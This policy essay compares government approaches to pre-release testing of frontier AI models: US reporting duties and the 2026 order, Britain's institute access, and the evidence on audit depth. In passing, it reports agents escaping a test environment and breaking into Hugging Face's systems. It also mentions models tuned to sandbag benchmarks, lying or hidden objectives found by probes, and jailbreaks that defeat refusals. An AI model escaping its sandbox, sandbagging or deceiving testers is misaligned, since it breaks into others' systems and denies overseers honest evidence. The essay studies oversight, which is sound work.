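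CAISI also got work that had more to do with competition than with safety. It would assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors and malign influence in those made by adversaries, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology. Looking for hidden flaws in Chinese models is reasonable work for people who test models, but it is awkward for them to defend American companies against foreign regulators while also having to find faults in those companies' products.

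The joint work with Britain continued for a while. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says both bodies tested the company's defences against jailbreaks before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses.

### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order deals mainly with cybersecurity, and its opening section repeats the administration's refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* nevertheless describes it as part of a move towards a "more cautious, custodial stance" by an administration that had previously given AI companies considerable freedom.

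Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things. First, they had to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Second, they had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. According to the text in the Federal Register, the framework would let developers do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
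- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, government testers could have it from 1 September, three months before the public. If the developer releases the model to the public without first giving it to trusted partners, the order sets no date to count back from.

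Thirty days is also a maximum. A company could offer two days of access, or 30 days of chatbot access without fine-tuning, and still be consistent with the order's text. The order doesn't settle the minimum length or the type of access, though the framework may.

The purpose of testing also shifted. In 2024 the institutes wanted to learn what a model could do and pass suggestions to its developer. The 2026 order gives more weight to preparing everyone else. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government and its chosen partners can use it to find and repair them before attackers get the model. A few weeks' warning is valuable for this even if the government can't stop the release. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding such flaws and distributing repairs, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and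 local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order also changed who was in charge. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work under section 3, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered. Officials must consult NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI. Under Biden's memorandum, the NSA's classified tests had supplemented the institute's unclassified ones, whereas the only benchmark the order calls for is classified.

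The test of cyber ability also leaves out biological weapons, the main worry in much of the earlier testing, so they play no part in deciding whether a model is covered. A high score on a hacking benchmark does not show whether a model will break into a system without being asked. That had become a practical question by the time officials finished the framework, only weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

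### How voluntary was it?

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. An official therefore couldn't cite the section to order a company to wait for approval.

The disclaimer applies only to the interpretation of one section of the order and does not limit the government's powers under other laws. In the same month, the administration used export restrictions to cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider such actions alongside the voluntary framework, including how they might affect companies' willingness to comply.

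A developer deciding whether to share its next model would surely consider that precedent. It could legally refuse, but the officials it refused might have other ways to make its launch difficult. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed "whether it is truly voluntary after all" among the open questions. When the White House asked to test new models ahead of the British, an official said going first was the policy for every new frontier model. This suggests that by September companies weren't treating participation as much of a choice.

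The Congressional Research Service had the opposite worry, that major developers could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. A statute could close any of these gaps. Companies that did take part might face probing questions about their training data, model design and red-team results. The government would then hold a collection of sensitive information that attackers would want to steal, a danger critics had also raised about the reporting duty in Biden's order.

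Both concerns can be right. The largest American developers have government contracts, export licences and goodwill to protect, so they will probably cooperate. A smaller developer, or one that publishes its model weights and has little business with the government, has less to lose by ignoring the framework.

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline but did not publish it. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House would not disclose who else had seen it or when companies would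 start using the framework. More than a month later, the framework was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark itself secret. If developers know the questions, they can train a model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay below the threshold. A published list of the attacks that officials fear most would also help attackers. The UK institute kept most of its hacking problems private in 2024 without much controversy.

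This argument doesn't apply to the framework. Constantin reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, so the administration was withholding a document it hadn't classified. The framework presumably explains how a company submits a model, how long the review lasts and who sees the results. Publishing those rules seems unlikely to help a hacker. The UK institute published its scores and methods in 2024 while withholding the problems, and the US government could have done something similar.

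By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy and the allegation that secrecy could hide corruption. The allegation is not evidence that officials acted corruptly. But the framework lets them examine a company's most valuable product and help choose which businesses get it early, and those powers could be worth a lot of money. Outsiders would need to see at least the rules to check whether officials were using those powers fairly.

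Secrecy also favours the companies that saw the draft. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could plan their launches around it and perhaps influence its terms. A developer that wasn't consulted would have to ask the government how the process worked before deciding whether to join it.

### CAISSI and the White House

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired them within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became CAISI's acting director. By October its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The center's budget was $10 million a year, the same amount Congress had first allowed in 2024 and about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

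CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped appearing. By then OpenAI, whose products CAISSI was supposed to test, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. These details come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published on 8 November.

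The Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who did not want to be named. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news site The Information had reported earlier, on 12 October, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the body about six months before. Both accounts describe CAISSI officials reporting to the White House, but they differ on how formal the change was.

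Critics feared that officials close to the president would politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or alter or tone down test results to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public interest. Rumman Chowdhury had praised NIST in 2023 for much the same reason.

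Others thought that CAISI would gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. This is plausible, because an agency that can't compel companies depends on its influence, and a developer is more likely to respond to the White House than to a standards agency. The testers might also get warnings more easily to someone with the power to act on them.

CAISSI never had much independence, although the Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department. No statute protected it, its parent department answered to the president, and its first director had come from Biden's White House staff. The main protection for the 2024 results was that the institutes published them, with their methods, alongside a foreign partner that had run its own tests. If the White House had softened the finding on Sonnet's safeguards, the British report would have contradicted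 it. Outsiders have had no such check since CAISSI stopped publishing, which seems a bigger loss than the change in who receives its reports.

The Associated Press contrasted federal oversight of AI with car safety regulation, in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

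### Bills that would require testing

Only Congress can turn these arrangements into a general duty to test. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service told members of Congress they could keep the voluntary approach or require testing of certain models before release, and gave two examples of legislation.

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require pre-deployment evaluation of certain AI models. It focuses on civil rights, whereas the government's recent tests concentrated on cyberattacks and weapons. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is closer to those tests because it would set rules for transparency, assessment and the security testing of frontier models. However, it was only a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill.

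A law can require evaluation without having the government do it. The EU's AI Act requires the largest developers to evaluate their own models, and an American law could do the same or let them hire a private tester. If Congress wanted CAISI or the NSA to have a right to test unreleased models, it would have to write that right into the statute and specify how long the test lasts, how much access the agency gets and what happens if a model fails.

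In July, the first of these bills was still a proposal and the second had not been introduced. Four months later, the Associated Press still described the AI industry as one the government had largely trusted to police itself.

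## Reporting and direct access compared

At the end of 2023 the American reporting duty had not yet started, and there was little sign that Britain had received an unreleased model. The two countries' approaches are therefore easier to compare by their terms than by their results.

| | Who chooses the tests | Who runs them | What the government sees | When it sees it | Legal force | What follows a bad result |
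|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July commitments | The company, within five broad areas | Company staff and outsiders it picks | The company's public report | No deadline | Voluntary | The company decides |
| Reporting duty | The company | The company or testers it hires | Training plans, security measures, red-team results | "On an ongoing basis", with no link to release | Binding | The company describes any fix and decides on release |
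| US institute as announced | Unclear; the institute would help write standards | Unclear | Nothing unreleased, unless a company agrees | Not specified | None over companies | Not specified |
| UK route | The UK institute | Its staff and partners | Its own results on models that companies share | Before and after release, if companies agree | Voluntary | The institute can warn the company, which decides |

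The US institute's row is the emptiest because the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) described standards and test environments but no way for the institute to obtain models. None of the four designs let a government stop a release. The founding paper of Britain's institute, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated openly that the institute was not a regulator, that its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests, and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

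### A model above the threshold

Suppose an American company trains a model from February to April 2024 with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the order's threshold. It tests the model in May and June and releases it on 1 July, before NIST's red-teaming guidance is due. The model has two dangerous abilities. It can correct a beginner's mistakes in growing a pathogen, and it can find a certain flaw in the software that controls water treatment plants. The company's red teamers look for the pathogen ability and find it, but they don't test the model's hacking skills.

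Under the US route, the company has to report in late January that it is planning the training run and how it will protect the run from intruders. Later it has to report who holds the weights and how it guards them. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), doesn't require a release date. In May the company's testers get useful advice on the pathogen in 30 of 100 conversations. The company trains the model to refuse and repeats the test, and this time the testers get useful advice in two of 100. It has to send the Commerce Department the results and a description of the fix. The order sets no deadline for this, but if the company is prompt, it reports in mid-June. Officials can read the figures, but they can't test the model themselves. They receive no information about water plants, because the interim rule covers only tests that the company has run.

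The British government may not know in January that the training run exists, since nobody has to tell it. In May the UK institute asks for the model. The company agrees and gives British staff API access to a nearly finished version from 3 to 17 June. The founding paper lists both cyberattacks and biology among its priorities, so the staff spend a week on each. Working with people who defend water systems, they set the model to attack a copy of the control software, and the model finds the flaw. They also find prompts that get past the new refusals about pathogens. When the access ends, the institute tells the company what it found. The company adds a filter for hacking requests and releases the model two weeks later, without showing the filter to the institute.

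On release day, the US government knows that the model exists, how the company protects it, and what the company reported about pathogens. It doesn't know about the water plants or the prompts that defeat the refusals. The UK government has its own evidence of both dangers, but from a version two weeks out of date. It doesn't know whether the filter works or how easily someone could steal the weights. The UK government might warn the US government, since the chair's statement it published at Bletchley envisaged sharing results, but neither government can delay the launch.

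If the company had refused access, the US government's knowledge would not have changed, but the UK government would have known no more on 1 July than any new customer.

The example favours Britain because the company overlooked the flaw that British staff chose to look for. If the company had tested hacking thoroughly and the British staff had spent both weeks on biology, the US government would have known more about the water plants. In either case, only the US government was entitled to hear about the model five months before its release, and only the British government could check a result for itself.

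### The case for reporting

Reporting was a legal requirement, so any developer above the threshold would have to answer, including xAI, which had not signed the July commitments. Voluntary testing covers only the companies that agree to it, and those are probably the ones that already take the most care. Officials should probably worry most about a developer that refuses, and a reporting duty was the only 2023 design that entitled them to learn anything about such a developer's model while it was still in training.

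Reporting also required few resources. BIS later estimated that quarterly reports would take each company roughly eight weeks of one person's work a year. By contrast, *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI and data research body in London, puts the usual cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a regulator does far more than test models, but a government could start a survey long before it could build a testing agency.

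Reading reports takes fewer rare skills than attacking a model. The UK AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024, according to its third progress report. An agency that relied on reports, by contrast, could draw on the work of every company's red team, but it would still need someone who could tell a hard test from an easy one. BIS, which mainly handled export controls, was not an obvious place to find such people.

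Another advantage of reporting is that officials don't have to handle an unreleased model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the risks of giving outsiders deeper access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A tester might leak the weak points of a model's safeguards, work out parts of its design from the probabilities it gives to each word, or carry know-how from one company to another. But they think companies can control most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having testers work on site. A government can therefore test a model without holding its weights, which reduces this advantage of reporting.

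### The company's own account

Under the reporting duty, a company would choose the tests, run them and describe the results, so even an accurate report could mislead officials. Charnock and colleagues mention developers that report results only with a model's safeguards in place. Such a model might give no help with a pathogen in 100 conversations, but plenty of help once somebody publishes a jailbreak. An official who relied on the report would underestimate the danger.

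Specialists were already worried about this when the duty was new. Between January and April 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from model developers, testing companies, universities and civil society groups. The institute concluded in *Under the radar?* (2024) that developers could game an evaluation by picking favourable tests or training a model on the test questions. Interviewees also said that bad results didn't always change what a company did.

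More recent evidence comes from *Mapping Coverage and Gaps in First and Third Party Evaluations*, which covers 186 release reports by developers and 248 outside sources. It found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. This is imperfect evidence about the 2023 reporting duty, which concerned weapons and cyberattacks. Reports under that duty were also confidential, so a company might tell the government things it wouldn't publish. Still, companies had promised in July 2023 to report on bias too.

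A reporting duty also covers only the incidents that fit its definitions. In one recent incident, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), this did not trigger California's duty to report safety incidents, which state law defines narrowly. Legislators can rewrite a definition, but they will usually do so after it has missed an incident.

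### Tests that companies can't run

Direct access lets someone with no stake in the launch decide what to test. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government pointed out that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies and that outsiders couldn't verify the results. It also argued that "only governments" could run evaluations on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

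Companies could do some weapons testing without the government. OpenAI, for example, had hired weapons specialists to question GPT-4. But suppose that only government chemists know the step at which most attempts to make a certain nerve agent fail. With direct access, they can ask the model about that step, but they can't send the question to the company without giving away the secret.

The same problem makes an API awkward for classified tests, because every question goes to the company's servers, where staff may be able to read it. The founding paper listed "secure methods to prompt or fine-tune systems with sensitive data" among the tools that effective governance might need, which suggests that the government hadn't solved the problem in November 2023. To make full use of its classified information, a government would have to run the model on its own machines or trust vetted people at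 the company, and either is a much bigger request than an API account.

### Consent, staff and time

Britain had to ask companies for access. They had promised the Taskforce priority access, and in the founding paper the government wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the new institute. It isn't clear which companies had promised what, which makes it hard to shame one for breaking a promise. Sunak had named three companies in June. The Ada Lovelace Institute later listed four, adding Microsoft, while CSIS counted seven laboratories that had committed to testing at the government's institute. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* reported that it was not clear which models would be tested, or when.

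Relying on companies' consent could also affect what testers publish. An institute that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one. The UK institute may never have done this, but outsiders would struggle to tell if it had.

The institute had 23 researchers, a strong team by government standards, and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. But developers can release models at the same time. If four companies had each offered a model in the same month, the institute would have had about six researchers per model to cover biology, hacking, safeguards and loss of control.

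Testers were also short of time, and still are. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because there isn't time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

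More time doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a government tests one version and the public gets another, though this could happen without the company intending it.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow voluntary access can be even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Although this was a private inquiry after the event, OpenAI had the same power over it that a company has over voluntary government testing before release.

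### How much access changes the findings

Researchers usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings or fine-tune it. White-box access lets them examine all of its internals, including its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to frontier systems as often limited to a black-box API and still dependent on the developer's discretion.

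Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors with more access to a model find more, using small neural networks, called probes, as the auditors. They varied how much of the model each probe could access, how many queries it had and how large the probe was, then measured its performance on three tasks. A model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces numbers for the next. An ordinary user sees only the final output, while a probe with deeper access also receives numbers from the hidden layers.

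In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to the hidden layers cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the unfairness is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so a tester who can see enough outputs doesn't need to look inside the model.

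In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input, and the probe had to detect this. The probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the reported prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Access to the model's raw score for its prediction raised the probes' score by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first raised it by another 0.05, to about 0.69.

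The third task tested how well the probes detected lies told by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. They scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Further layers added almost nothing. The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, falling from 0.99 to 0.67 with full access and the most data. More access sometimes made this worse, perhaps because the probes were fitted too closely to one kind of lie.

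These results are only indirect evidence about pre-deployment testing, because the models in the first two tasks were tiny programs with five inputs and no task measured whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Still, the results count against a rule that governments should always demand the deepest access. A tester who wants to know whether the company is swapping answers needs to see inside the model, but one who is measuring bias might benefit more from additional queries.

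Deeper access seems important for finding hidden behaviour. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which teams looked for a secret objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team limited to an API did not. The teams may have differed in skill as well as access, so this single comparison isn't conclusive.

When testing for dangerous abilities, the main risk is a false negative, in which testers conclude that a model can't do something it can. Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning reduces that risk, but OpenAI did not allow ARC to fine-tune GPT-4. A company can also give testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it hasn't trained to refuse requests. Testers can use that version through an ordinary API without seeing the model's internals, which protects most of the company's design. But misuse of this version would be dangerous,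 so the company has to trust the testers.

### Why red-team scores are hard to compare

A government that receives reports from several companies will want to know whose model is most dangerous. Companies often summarise red teaming as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that people often draw conclusions from these rates that the evidence doesn't support.

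The number of attempts per prompt can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose two companies test identical models with the same 100 harmful prompts, and each prompt has a 5% chance of working per try. One company tries each prompt once and reports a success rate of about 5%. The other tries each prompt 20 times and counts it as a success if any try works, so its expected rate is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An official who saw only the two percentages would conclude that the second model was far less safe.

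Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial, where no one would judge a new drug by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among those who didn't. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison in red teaming. First, the rates must estimate comparable quantities, which depends on the kinds of attack, the definition of success and the test conditions. Second, each rate must measure its quantity accurately. A program that judges answers by searching for certain words, for instance, may count a polite refusal as a success. Accurate measurement alone isn't enough, since a tester could define a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly.

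The interim reporting rule met neither condition. It specified no common attacks or definition of success, and NIST's guidance was still a draft when Trump revoked the order. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that red teaming lacked standards for comparing results, and the problem persisted. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports leave out the level and type of access, the testers' backgrounds and any conflicts of interest. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether two results are comparable.

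Direct access helps here because one team can run the same test on every model. But the team's methods can still change between tests, as they may have in the joint US and UK tests of 2024.

Results that officials can't compare may still be useful. If a company reports that its model gave someone working instructions for a pathogen, officials know the danger exists, whatever the success rate. A low rate is much less informative, because it could mean that the model is safe or that the testers didn't try very hard.

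### Compulsion and access together

On paper, the United States had no access to models, but it could compel companies to hand over information about their tests. It could not compel them to run any. Britain had a promise of access, which gave it no right to a particular model. The difference partly reflected the laws available rather than a considered preference for one method, because Britain lacked a power that the United States already had in the Defense Production Act.

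Reporting and direct access are compatible, and each makes the other more useful. In the earlier example, notice of the training run in January would have given British staff four months to prepare a test for water plants, and the company's results on pathogens would have shown them where to start. With a right to test the release version, they could also have checked the filter. Testers have often had much less to work with. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues. Testers who could read those results could check such a claim themselves.

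A stronger reporting duty could also work without government testers. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, but regulators set the standards of evidence and decide whether a drug can go on sale. An AI law could likewise let companies do the testing while officials specified the tests, which would remove much of the companies' freedom to pick easy tests. This approach wouldn't help with classified questions, and it would require a good testing standard, which nobody had in 2023.

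In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that Britain combine reporting with direct access. Companies would have to give the UK AI Safety Institute and other regulators access to models, training data and documentation, and officials could block a release that seemed too unsafe. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing means little without a statutory power to refuse approval. Yet two months later, in *Under the radar?*, it ranked licensing and mandatory safety testing as the least viable of three uses for current evaluations, behind exploring risks and investigating particular models or companies.

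Both positions are defensible, because a government may need the power to block a model before it has a reliable test for when to use that power. But they are a reason to treat the right to test separately from the right to stop a release. Blocking a model needs strong evidence because a wrong decision could cost the company a great deal, whereas testing one unnecessarily takes a few weeks of staff time and perhaps delays the release briefly. Parliament or Congress could grant the right to test now and leave the power to block until the tests improve.

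By late 2026 the United States had versions of both 2023 designs, at different levels of government. California required reports from large developers but had no right to test their models, while the June 2026 order let federal agencies test models if developers agreed. The federal arrangement now resembles Britain's, with more secrecy. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres, which don't rely on AI developers for money, to assess the evaluation standards. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and developers could still decline to take part.
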